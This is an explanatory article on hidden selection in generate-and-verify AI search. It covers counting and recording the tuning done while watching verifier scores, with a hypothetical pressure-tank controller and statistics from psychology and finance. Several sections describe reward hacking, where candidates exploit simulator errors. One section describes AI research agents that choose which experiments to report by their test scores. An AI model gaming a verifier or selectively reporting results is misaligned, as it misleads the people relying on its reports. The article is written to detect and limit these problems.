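# Tuning an AI generator while watching its verifier's scores: how to count, record and limit the hidden selection

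## Generators, verifiers and the tuning that happens between them

Generate-and-verify search gets designs, plans or computer programs from an AI system without requiring the developer to trust that system. The AI system, or generator, proposes candidates. A separate program, the verifier, scores each candidate against a specification, and the developer uses the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates the generator draws. Candidates are easy to generate, so n can be large, and a careful developer reports it with the result, for example as "best of 100".

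Anyone deciding whether to rely on the result needs to know how many attempts were scored, because the top score out of many is weaker evidence than the same score on a first attempt. But developers have often looked at the verifier's scores before the final run, while choosing a prompt, a random seed and the hyperparameters (numerical settings, such as how varied the generator's output should be). If they tried several options and kept whatever scored well, that was also a search. When the stated budget covers only the final run, this earlier search becomes hidden selection, which raises the score in a way that readers of the report can't see.

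### Three components and a storage tank

The standard vocabulary for verification comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper which argues that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees and that tests alone cannot supply them. It describes three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system, or one particular output of it, meets the specification relative to the world model, so the evidence applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

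In an invented example, a company stores gas under pressure in a tank and wants a controller, a small program that reads the pressure gauge and opens or closes a vent valve. The specification sets an upper and a lower limit on the pressure. The world model is a simulator with equations for how the gas warms in the sun, how fast the pump fills the tank and how quickly the valve responds. A language model writes candidate controllers. The verifier runs each candidate through a fixed set of simulated days and returns the share of days on which the pressure stayed within the limits.

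Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They want level 8 or above. The tank's verifier is a standard set of tests, which puts it at level 2.

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on how the developer produced the AI system. For a proof this seems right, because a theorem about the simulated tank is true whether the generator needed one attempt or ten thousand. But the theorem doesn't cover the difference between the simulated tank and the real steel one. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple version. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven safe over k steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. With ε at one in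 a thousand and 100 steps, that is about 90%.

But ε has to cover whichever policy the search picks. If the engineers estimated ε from ordinary operation and the search then picked a controller that drives the tank into states where the simulator is inaccurate, ε was too low for that controller, so the 90% is too high.

### Why some designers cap the search

Suppose the vent valve opens instantly in the simulator, but the real valve takes two seconds. A controller that lets the pressure climb to the limit before opening the valve will score very well in simulation but overshoot the limit on site. A candidate that scores well because the world model is wrong about it is called an exploit.

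Suppose the generator writes this exploit in one of every thousand candidates on average. The chance of at least one exploit among 100 draws is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. It rises to 63% among 1,000 draws and nearly 100% among 10,000. If the exploit outscores the legitimate controllers, it will be selected whenever it appears.

More generally, best-of-n can make any given candidate at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw. Capping n therefore limits how far selection can pull the result away from what the generator would have written anyway. This idea predates today's generators. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" as a safer alternative to agents that maximize an objective which leaves out things their operators care about. A quantilizer picks at random from the top options instead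 of taking the best one. A reader commenting on *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects this to capped search, arguing that sampling N actions and taking the best is simpler and almost as good.

Some evidence suggests that long searches do go wrong in this way. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a learned verifier chose from a language model's answers, and accuracy improved up to 400 answers per problem, then began to fall. The paper suggests that a larger search is more likely to find answers that fool the verifier. Its experiments generally stopped at 100 answers per problem, which captured most of the benefit.

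An experiment in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the tank, because the verifier was a physics simulator whose errors the experimenters knew exactly. At each decision, a robot's control model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. The simulator predicted the result of each and scored it, half for safety and half for progress on the task, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The experimenters added errors only to the simulator that did the scoring, either noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. They could then rescore every chosen action with the intact simulator.

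On one task, placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the correct score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The experimenters also tried discarding every candidate that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe and taking the best of the rest. The chosen candidate was in fact unsafe at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. A filter that relies on the verifier's own predictions can't remove these unsafe actions, because those predictions are wrong.

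More search still helped a little on average. Over all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, the robot finished safely in 47.0% of episodes with 75 candidates, against 43.8% with a single candidate and no selection. With the intact simulator, the rate with 75 candidates was 49.8%. The sharp reversals come from tasks that Khattar and colleagues chose because they show the effect, as they rightly state. Some of these tasks had only ten episodes per setting.

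So a cap protects against a risk whose size the designer doesn't know. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point past which further optimization stops raising the true reward, but it also lists cases where the true reward rises throughout or falls from the start. A designer would have to run tests on a real tank to find its threshold. One alternative to a cap, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to subtract a penalty from each score based on how uncertain the score is. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy then kept rising with n, while with plain best-of-n it rose and then fell.

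### The counted search and the uncounted one

The tank's developer chose a cap and accurately reports "best of 100 candidates". In the weeks before that run, the developer tried 40 configurations of the generator. A configuration is the full combination of prompt, seed, hyperparameters, checkpoint (the saved version of the model) and surrounding code. The developer ran the generator with each configuration, looked at the scores from the same verifier and decided what to try next. The final run used the best of the 40.

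The inner loop draws 100 candidates and keeps the controller with the highest score. The outer loop changes the configuration, checks the scores, and keeps or drops the change. The cap and the sentence in the report cover only the inner loop. It makes no difference whether a person runs the outer loop by hand or a script sweeps through the settings, as long as the scores determine which changes stay.

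The whole search covered more than 100 candidates, and how many more depends on how many each trial scored. The cap limits how far selection can depart from the generator's own output, but that is reassuring only if the developer settled on the generator before looking at any scores.

Suppose the developer adds a line to the prompt in configuration 23 to request controllers that use the full pressure range. The generator now produces the late-venting exploit once in 20 candidates instead of once in a thousand. Scores jump, so the developer, who has never timed the valve, keeps the line. In the final run, the chance of at least one exploit among 100 candidates is now above 99%, up from about 10% under the original prompt, even though the cap was in force the whole time.

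### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists have had a similar problem with p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the data in hand if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant, so a researcher who tests an effect that doesn't exist should get a false positive about 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) argued that the real rate was far higher. They blamed "researcher degrees of freedom", the many decisions a researcher can leave open until the results are in, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to treat as outliers, which conditions to compare and which control variables to include.

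To show how bad it could get, they set out to support a claim that has to be false. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the participants' fathers' ages, they found that the Beatles listeners were younger, by date of birth, than the others (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040). The participants were real and the statistical method was normal.

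Then Simmons and colleagues reprinted the study with the missing parts restored. The full study had 34 participants and a third song. They had analyzed the data after every ten or so participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked participants for their mothers' ages, their political orientation, the square root of 100 and several other things, any of which could have gone into the analysis if it had helped. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, p was .33.

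They also simulated 15,000 samples of random numbers for each scenario to see how often a researcher with such choices would find a significant result when no real effect existed.

| What the researcher leaves open | False positives at p < .05 |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to bring gender into the analysis | 11.7% |
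| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Any one of these looks harmless, but a researcher who has all four is more likely than not to find an effect in noise. In another of the paper's simulations, a researcher starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after each additional one, stopping when the result is significant or each group reaches 50, and gets a false positive 22% of the time. This is probably the closest case in the paper to a developer who tunes a generator while watching the verifier's scores.

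None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues attributed it to ambiguous decisions combined with a wish for a significant result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can have the problem even after running a single analysis. They thought that most researchers neither register all their analytic choices, φ, in advance, which would avoid the problem, nor fish by running many analyses and reporting the best. Most run one analysis, but their choices are a function φ(y) of the data y. Those choices are reasonable given the data, but different data would have led to different and equally reasonable choices. For example, a researcher who finds a pattern among men but not women may have a theory that explains it, but would also have had a theory if the pattern had appeared among women instead.

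This is why "I only tried one thing" is a poor defense. A more restrained developer of the tank's controllers might look at a first batch of scores, see that the controllers fail on hot days and add one sentence about heat to the prompt. If they had failed on cold nights, the sentence would have been about cold. The developer didn't choose among 40 configurations, but the final one still depends on the verifier's scores. Gelman later made the same argument about data processing in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018). For the tank, those choices would include which malformed controllers the code repairs and which it discards.

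As in psychology, undisclosed choices based on results can mislead even when people make them in good faith. But the percentages from psychology don't carry over to verifier scores. A significance test has a known error rate when there is nothing to find, so Simmons and colleagues could measure how much such choices raised it. A verifier score has no such baseline. If a controller keeps the pressure within limits on 97% of simulated days, the reader can't tell from that figure how often a bad controller would do as well. People have to measure how much tuning inflates a verifier's scores case by case.

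Errors in the verifier also last longer than flukes in a sample. A chance finding about Beatles listeners will most likely vanish with new listeners, but the late-venting controller will pass the tank's verifier again on a rerun, because the simulated valve still opens instantly. Tuning is also meant to raise the score. A psychologist who gets a lower p-value by dropping a condition has improved nothing, whereas the developer who added the sentence about heat may well have a better controller. Forty rounds of tuning could easily produce some real improvement and some exploitation of the simulator, and both raise the score.

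## Listing the choices a developer makes while watching scores

Estimating how much tuning inflated a score requires knowing what the developer tuned. The first step is therefore to list every choice that went into the final result and that the verifier's scores may have influenced. Someone on the project should write the list, because most of the evidence is in the team's notes, job histories and memories.

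A choice belongs on the list if the verifier's output could have changed it. Output includes anything the verifier produces, such as a pass or fail, a ranking, or a log of which simulated days went wrong. If the tank's developer picked a language model because the company already had a license for it, different scores would not have changed that choice, so it stays off the list. The sentence about heat is listed because the developer added it after seeing controllers fail on hot days. The test also covers Gelman and Loken's case of a single decision that would have been different with other scores.

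### Making the inventory

Working backward from the final configuration, the developer can list each part of the generator's setup, then each part of the verifier that someone could have altered during the project. Each entry should record which values the part has had, who or what saw scores under each value, and why the last value stayed. Version histories, job queues and the model provider's bills often show runs that everyone has forgotten. A log kept from the start would save most of this work. If nobody remembers why a value stayed, it still belongs on the list, since an unnecessary entry adds only one line and leaving out a real choice makes the search look smaller than it was.

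These are the ten places to look:

| Choice | What the developer sees | What gets kept | What usually goes unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Scores before and after each edit | The wording with the best scores | The discarded wordings |
| Random seed | Different scores from otherwise identical runs | The seed of the best run | How many seeds there were and how far apart they scored |
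| Sampling temperature (how varied the output is) | Scores at each setting | The setting with the best scores | The other settings |
| Training hyperparameters | Scores of models trained in different ways | The best model | Failed and abandoned training runs |
| Checkpoint | Scores rising and falling during training | The checkpoint at the peak | Which scores located the peak |
| Surrounding code | Scores before and after a change to tools, memory or parsing | Changes that helped | Changes that didn't |
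| Retries | A failed or low-scoring attempt | A later attempt | The earlier attempts and the rule for trying again |
| Stopping time | The best score so far | The result on the day the developer was satisfied | Whether anyone had set the end in advance |
| Dropped test cases | Which cases the candidates fail | The remaining cases | The dropped cases and the reasons |
| Verifier version | Scores of the same candidates under two versions | One of the versions | Which version guided the tuning |

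Retries are easy to overlook because the code often handles them automatically. If the code requests a new controller only when one fails to compile, the retries don't depend on the verifier's scores. But if it requests a new one whenever the score falls below 80%, the final run has scored more than its stated 100 candidates.

Developers may not think of the last two rows as tuning, because these choices change the verifier, not the generator. Suppose day 17 of the simulation includes a pump fault, and almost every controller fails that day. The developer looks into the fault, decides it's unrealistic and removes the day. This may well be correct, but nobody would have looked into day 17 if the controllers had passed.

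"Stopping time" covers both the length of a training run and the day tuning ends. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning results easier to verify, lists two bad practices related to stopping time. One is checking test results during training, which lets a developer stop when the results look good. The other is picking the best checkpoint from several training attempts, which the paper suggests may explain some results that nobody else can reproduce.

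*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) provides some evidence for the last column of the table. It surveyed the model cards, the documents that describe models to their users, of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Among the 200 models drawn at random, 65% of the cards listed the training hyperparameters and 56% listed a fixed seed. Across all 300, only two cards disclosed that the developer had chosen the released run from several seeds, and only four disclosed a choice among configurations. Some developers will have trained once and had nothing to disclose, so the survey doesn't show how many left something out. It does show that a card that lists every final setting will rarely include how the developer arrived at those settings.

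Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so people try many and don't report the discarded ones in the published paper. A paper can present one prompt without mentioning the dozens of versions that came before it.

### How far one choice can move a score

The best evidence on prompt wording comes from embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some of these models also take a short instruction, and the standard benchmark scores each of them with a single instruction per task. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had language models write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, checked the instructions by hand and used them to test six embedding models. For most of the models,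 the published score was higher than the model's median score across these instructions.

That is what we'd expect if developers had tried several prompts and reported the best, but a model may also simply work best with the instruction its developer designed it for. On three tasks, the BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of their range, which nobody would have selected on purpose. So the study is better evidence of how much selection could change scores than of how much selection took place. Trying a small set of prompts could raise a model's score by up to 10 percentage points. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the other five kept their defaults. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could put any of the six models in first place by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst.

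Random seeds can matter even more, particularly when the test is short. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, using 16 different seeds. The scores ranged from 41.7% to 65.0%, with an average of about 55%. A developer who tried all 16 seeds and reported only the best score would have overstated the model's average by about ten points. With the seed that gave 65.0%, a model from the same series with twice as many parameters scored only 62.7%.

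The lucky seed had little advantage on AIME25, the next set in the series, where it scored 41.7% and the seed that had done worst on AIME24 scored 40.0%. The range was also narrower on GPQA Diamond, a longer test with 198 questions, where the same 16 seeds gave scores from 51.0% to 58.6%.

Repeating the test doesn't help if the seed stays the same. Zhu and colleagues repeated each test 16 times per seed, but the 7-billion-parameter model's results always stopped changing by the second run. Describing these results as "averaged over 16 runs" would make them seem more reliable than they are.

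Significance tests don't solve this either. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulated a researcher who takes ten runs of a method and keeps the top three. The method had no real advantage over the baseline, but a t-test at the .05 level indicated an advantage in 14% to 19% of the simulations, depending on the setting. A cruder comparison based on standard deviations did so in 35% to 40%.

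The entry for seeds should record whether the developer compared averages or single runs. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 12 configurations with five runs each. Picking the configuration with the best average means choosing among 12 options, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60.

Details of the test also change scores. For the models in the main experiments of Zhu and colleagues, switching between published versions of the same mathematics problems changed scores by up to 3.9 points, while an identical rerun changed them by at most 1.4. Rearranging the answer options on GPQA Diamond changed scores by more than 5 points in most cases. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed them by at most 2 points.

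Most developers can vary several of these things at once. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied social scientists' use of language models to label texts, for example by political ideology, and then test hypotheses with the labels. They ran 18 models with differently worded prompts on 37 labeling tasks from published studies, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

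These percentages describe what someone could get by searching every combination for the answer they wanted. People who choose one reasonable configuration and stick with it do better, but even with the best models they would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. Choosing the prompt carefully gave little protection, since prompt engineering accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk.

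Vaccaro found a similar spread when she ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates toward it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the model, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers. A researcher who picked three models that showed anchoring could have reported a consistent effect across them, which would look like a robustness check.

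The percentages don't apply to the tank, because neither study involved a verifier that scores designs. But there too, a handful of ordinary choices, each defensible, can be enough to produce almost any result.

### A setting chosen on the test period

Documented cases of such a choice are hard to find because the developer must have recorded it. *FinMem* (2023) provides one. It describes an AI agent that trades one company's shares at a time and has three risk settings: risk-seeking, risk-averse and "self-adaptive", which turns cautious after losses. The developers trained the agent on data from August 2021 to October 2022 and tested it on the following six months. Past share prices served as the verifier, and the score was the return the agent would have made.

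The developers tested all three risk settings and, for each stock, reported the one with the highest test-period return. They say so in one sentence of the implementation details. They reported the risk-seeking setting for Microsoft and the self-adaptive one for Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Coinbase.

The paper doesn't give the returns of the losing settings in that test, so we can't work out how much this added. In a separate test on Tesla shares over a partly different period, the self-adaptive setting gained 54.7%, the risk-averse one lost 12.5% and the risk-seeking one lost 19.4%, so the setting can make a very large difference. On Netflix, the reported gain of 36.4% was less than one percentage point better than buying and holding the shares, and a free choice among three settings could easily account for a lead of that size.

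In their review of 18 studies of trading agents, Xu and colleagues note that FinMem also reports five repeated trials and a significance test, but that neither corrects for the choice of setting. Repeated trials show how much the results vary from run to run, and the significance test compared FinMem with its strongest rival after the setting had been chosen. None of the 16 studies to which the question applied met the review's full standard for dealing with selection and repeated runs. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand and don't offer this as a rate for the whole field.

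An inventory would have included a second choice, the language model at the core of the agent. The developers compared five models using Tesla shares from June to December 2022, and they state that GPT-4-Turbo's result was a main factor in choosing it for the main test. About twelve weeks of that comparison fall inside the main test period. The developers don't mention this overlap in the sentence about risk settings, and a reader would have to compare dates from two parts of the paper to notice it.

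### Hard cases

Fixing a crash usually stays off the list, because the developer would repair it whatever the scores were. But suppose the code passes the pressure to the controller in the wrong units without producing an error message, and the developer finds the bug only because the scores are poor. The repair is correct, but it belongs on the list because a mistake that raised the scores might still be there. A crash fix also belongs on the list if the developer tried two repairs and kept the one that scored better.

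A developer who reads 20 of the generator's controllers without seeing any scores, finds half of them impossible to follow and asks for simpler code in the prompt hasn't used the verifier, so the edit stays off the list. But the edit goes on the list if the 20 controllers came from a folder sorted by score, or if the developer remembers from last week's scores that simple controllers do well, since those earlier scores then affected the decision.

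Defaults inherited from an earlier project are harder to judge, because the current developer may not have chosen them. Suppose a colleague tuned the temperature on the same tank simulator a year ago and the new project copied the value. Different scores then would have led to a different value now, so the temperature goes on the list, with the number of earlier trials or "unknown". If the earlier project used a different simulator, listing the temperature depends on whether the two simulators share errors, such as a valve that opens instantly. A library's default is usually harmless, but an unusual value, such as a seed of 7716, would need an explanation. In the random sample of Choi and colleagues, 84% of the cards with a fixed seed gave it as 42, the value that a common training library fills in.

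An automated prompt optimizer rewrites the prompt, has the verifier score the result and keeps the improvements. Every prompt the verifier scored belongs in the inventory, even if the developer never looked at a score. Where those scores come from also matters. ATLAS, one of the trading agents that Xu and colleagues reviewed, revises its prompt using feedback from one period and applies the new prompt to later periods. They say this separates part of the selection from its use, but they found the full search history insufficiently documented. The same arrangement would help less with the tank, because the simulated days used for tuning and those used for testing have the same faulty valve. Testing on different days would only remove the advantage of lucky days.

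In the last case, an AI agent runs the whole loop, and its choices count too. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Neither system accessed the test data during training. But each chose which experiments to report using an internal reward that favored strong test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. Results could therefore be selected on test scores without the person using the system selecting anything.

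Some developers now give their agents explicit rules about these choices. The instructions in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) forbid choosing seeds, data splits or stopping points after seeing results, and require the agent to disclose any tuning. *RSI-Master* (2026), which concerns agents that improve models on their own, covers many of the choices in the table above, including stopping conditions, system prompts, changes in the verifier and "retaining only lucky seeds".

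A rule like this doesn't show that the agent followed it, so whoever writes the inventory should work from the agent's logs rather than its write-up. Luo and colleagues tested the difference by having a language model look for methodological problems in the two systems' work. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

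## Working out the search that a reported budget leaves out

The inventory doesn't show how much the listed choices mattered, but a developer can estimate that with a few lines of arithmetic. The calculation depends on how the search was done, because trying 40 seeds, trying 40 prompts and making ten changes in a row have different effects, even if each is reported as "best of 100 candidates". The tank's figures in these calculations are illustrative. Developers on a real project wouldn't know the true exploit rates or pass rates in advance, so they would have to repeat each calculation with a range of plausible values.

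### Forty seeds

Suppose the developer settles on a prompt and every other setting without looking at any scores, then does the full run of 100 candidates once with each of 40 seeds. The developer keeps the run with the highest-scoring controller, discards the other 39 and reports "best of 100". The seed only affects which candidates the generator writes, so all 40 runs draw from the same distribution, and the reported controller is the best of 4,000 candidates. Anyone who reruns the published seed should get the same 100 controllers and the same winner, so a successful replication is no evidence that the other runs didn't happen.

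The usual measure of how far selection has moved the result from the generator's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability in a single draw and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that best-of-N selects. The standard formula, in units called nats, is

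KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, we give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of single draws that score below it. In a single draw, u is uniform. The best of N has a rank below t only if all N candidates do, which has probability t^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). Because the single-draw density is 1, this is also the ratio of a candidate's probability under best-of-N to its probability under a single draw. For the best of N, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the ratio is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

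The reported search of 100 candidates comes to 3.6 nats, and the actual search of 4,000 comes to 7.3. Exponentiating these figures shows that, on geometric average, choosing from 100 candidates makes the selected controller about 37 times as likely as it would be in a single draw, and choosing from 4,000 makes it about 1,470 times as likely.

The formula is an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and showed that it is close to the true value when the generator is unlikely to write the same output twice in N draws. Their counterexample to equality is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better one every time, a shift of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large N becomes. A generator that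 keeps writing the same few controllers would therefore have moved less than 7.3 nats.

The divergence is also an average, so it is a poor guide to rare outputs. If the generator writes an exploit once in 100,000 candidates, much less often than the late-venting one, the chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.99999^100, or 0.1%, in 100 draws and 3.9% in 4,000 draws. That chance is 39 times as high, while the divergence has doubled. For a rare exploit, the relevant limit is still the factor of N that motivates a cap. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences. As the weight shifts from the average to the most favored output, the bound approaches ln N, the logarithm of that factor.

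The extra draws improve ordinary quality much less. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N candidates beats a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Going from 100 candidates to 4,000 raises that maximum from 99.0% to 99.98%.

### Forty prompts, one of them bad

Changing the prompt changes what the generator writes, so counting candidates is no longer enough. Suppose the developer writes 40 prompts before seeing any scores. With 39 of them, the generator writes an exploit once in 100,000 candidates. With the remaining prompt, which perhaps asks for controllers that use the full pressure range, it writes one in every 100. As before, an exploit outscores every legitimate controller. The developer draws 50 trial candidates, or probes, from each prompt, keeps the prompt that produced the highest score, and then runs best-of-100 with fresh candidates.

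The bad prompt produces at least one exploit in its 50 probes with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. When it does, it has the highest score and the developer keeps it, unless another prompt has also produced an exploit, which is unlikely. The final run then contains an exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance that both happen. The developer can also keep the bad prompt by luck when its probes contain no exploit, which adds about one percentage point.

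A reader who knew the ordinary exploit rate and the reported budget would have calculated a risk of 0.1%. Including the probes raises the count to 2,100 candidates, but at the ordinary rate that still gives only about 2%. The bad prompt's presence on the list doesn't explain the 25% by itself either, because picking one of the 40 prompts at random would have given a risk of 1.7%. Most of the 25% comes from choosing the prompt by score, because the verifier gives the bad prompt a high score instead of flagging it.

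More thorough tuning makes this worse. With 200 probes per prompt, the bad prompt produces an exploit during tuning 87% of the time, and more than half of final runs contain one. Putting the best tuning probe into the final pool of 100 also adds risk, raising the original 25% to about 42%.

A general bound covers any rule for choosing among configurations fixed in advance. Imagine that the developer draws a final pool of n candidates from every configuration, including the ones that lose. The winner's pool is one of these, so it can contain an exploit only if at least one of the pools does. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the separate pools, and a pool whose configuration has exploit rate p contains an exploit with probability at most n·p. Therefore

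P(exploit in the final pool) ≤ n × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀)

For 40 seeds with the same rate of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 100 × 40 × 0.00001, or 4%, just above the 3.9% calculated directly. For the 40 prompts, it is 100 × (0.01 + 39 × 0.00001), or about 1.04, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

If the developer draws the final candidates only after choosing the prompt, a tighter limit of 63% applies, reached when the developer always chooses the bad prompt. The 39 safe prompts don't lower either limit, because both depend on the exploit rate of the worst prompt, which the developer can't determine from the scores.

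### Luck in the winning score

Tuning also inflates scores when there are no exploits. Suppose a developer tests 50 controllers from each of 40 configurations, and every configuration has a true pass rate of 30%. By chance, the observed pass rates will scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and the developer keeps the configuration with the highest rate.

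Finance has a formula for this, because investment firms routinely try many trading strategies on past prices and present the best. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed correcting the winner's score for the number of trials. The correction uses an approximation for how many standard deviations above the average the best of N independent, normally distributed scores will land:

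E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. For N = 40, the two values are 1.96 and 2.36, and their weighted average is 2.19. Multiplying this by 6.5 percentage points gives about 14 points, so the winner's pass rate appears to be about 44% rather than 30%. On 50 new controllers, it should return to about 30%.

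The winner's expected score rises very slowly with the number of configurations, N. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) note in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that the expected maximum stays below √(2 ln N). On the tank, the winner would reach 40% with ten configurations and only 49% with 400.

Longer tests help more, though the inflation falls only with the square root of their length. With 200 probes per configuration instead of 50, the winner would appear to pass 37% of the time. Cutting the inflation to two points would take about 2,500 probes for each of the 40 configurations. Bailey and colleagues make the same calculation for trading strategies, scored by their Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess). Someone with five years of prices should try no more than 45 independent configurations, because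 beyond that a strategy with no skill is almost sure to reach an annual ratio of 1.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies the correction to a real log of 545 trials. With 139 days of test data, the best trial should have reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day by luck alone, far higher than any strategy in the study achieved. The threshold was higher for later strategies because the log had grown to 1,620 trials.

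Assuming that all 40 configurations are equally good is the pessimistic case. A developer can check this assumption by comparing the spread of the observed pass rates with the spread that chance would produce. Suppose the rates average 30% but have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 6.5. Chance then accounts for about 42% of the variance (6.5² out of 10²), and real differences account for the rest. The winner would show a pass rate of about 52%, and if the real differences are also roughly normal, it should get about 43% on a fresh test. About 13 points of its 22-point lead over the average would be real, and the other nine would be due to chance.

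All of this assumes that the noise is roughly normal. If the verifier occasionally makes very large errors, the top score can be much further from the truth.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which an investment manager emails a market forecast to many people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. After a month, the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, one in 1,024 of the original recipients has seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

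Tuning in steps has the same branching structure, but the developer follows only one branch. Suppose the developer runs one configuration in each of ten rounds, learns from the verifier only whether its score reached a target, and uses the answers so far to decide what to change next. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 2^10, or 1,024, different ways, and each could lead to a different final configuration. The developer ran only ten configurations but could have ended with any of 1,024, which is a count of what Gelman and Loken call forking paths.

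Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this into a guarantee. They name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of the problem. Their argument from description length goes as follows:

1. An analyst uses the same data repeatedly, and each step may depend on the results of earlier steps.
2. If someone could write down all the earlier results in k bits, the last step can start from at most 2^k different sets of results.
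3. For any one of these, fixed before anyone collected the data, the last step goes wrong with probability at most β. "Going wrong" can mean any undesirable outcome, such as a score far above the true value.
4. The chance that at least one of the 2^k possible versions goes wrong is at most 2^k·β, so this also limits the chance for the version that the analyst actually reaches.

For the tank, the data are the simulated days. To keep the example simple, suppose each configuration writes one controller, and the verifier scores it on a fixed set of days drawn at random from all possible weather. The developer wants to be 95% sure that the final controller's score is less than ten points above its true success rate. For a controller chosen before anyone drew the days, a standard inequality that Dwork and colleagues also use limits the chance of a larger error to e^(−2m × 0.1²), where m is the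 number of days. Multiplying by the number of possible final controllers gives these requirements:

| How the developer arrives at the controller | Possible final controllers | Simulated days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on one in advance | 1 | 150 |
| Picks the best of ten written in advance | 10 | 265 |
| Ten rounds, with one yes-or-no answer each | 1,024 | 497 |
| Ten rounds, with a score to the nearest 0.1% each | about 10^30 | about 3,600 |

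Each additional bit takes about 35 days, so the information the developer learns in each round matters as much as the number of rounds. Dwork and colleagues also give algorithms that limit this information.

The bound describes the worst case because step 4 adds up the failures of all 1,024 versions as if no two ever failed together and the developer always ended up at one that failed. Real versions overlap, since most of the 1,024 controllers would share most of their code and do unusually well on the same days. Much of what the developer learns is also true in general. For example, "Controllers fail on hot days" is useful for any set of days, and acting on it shouldn't bring the final score any closer to the bound.

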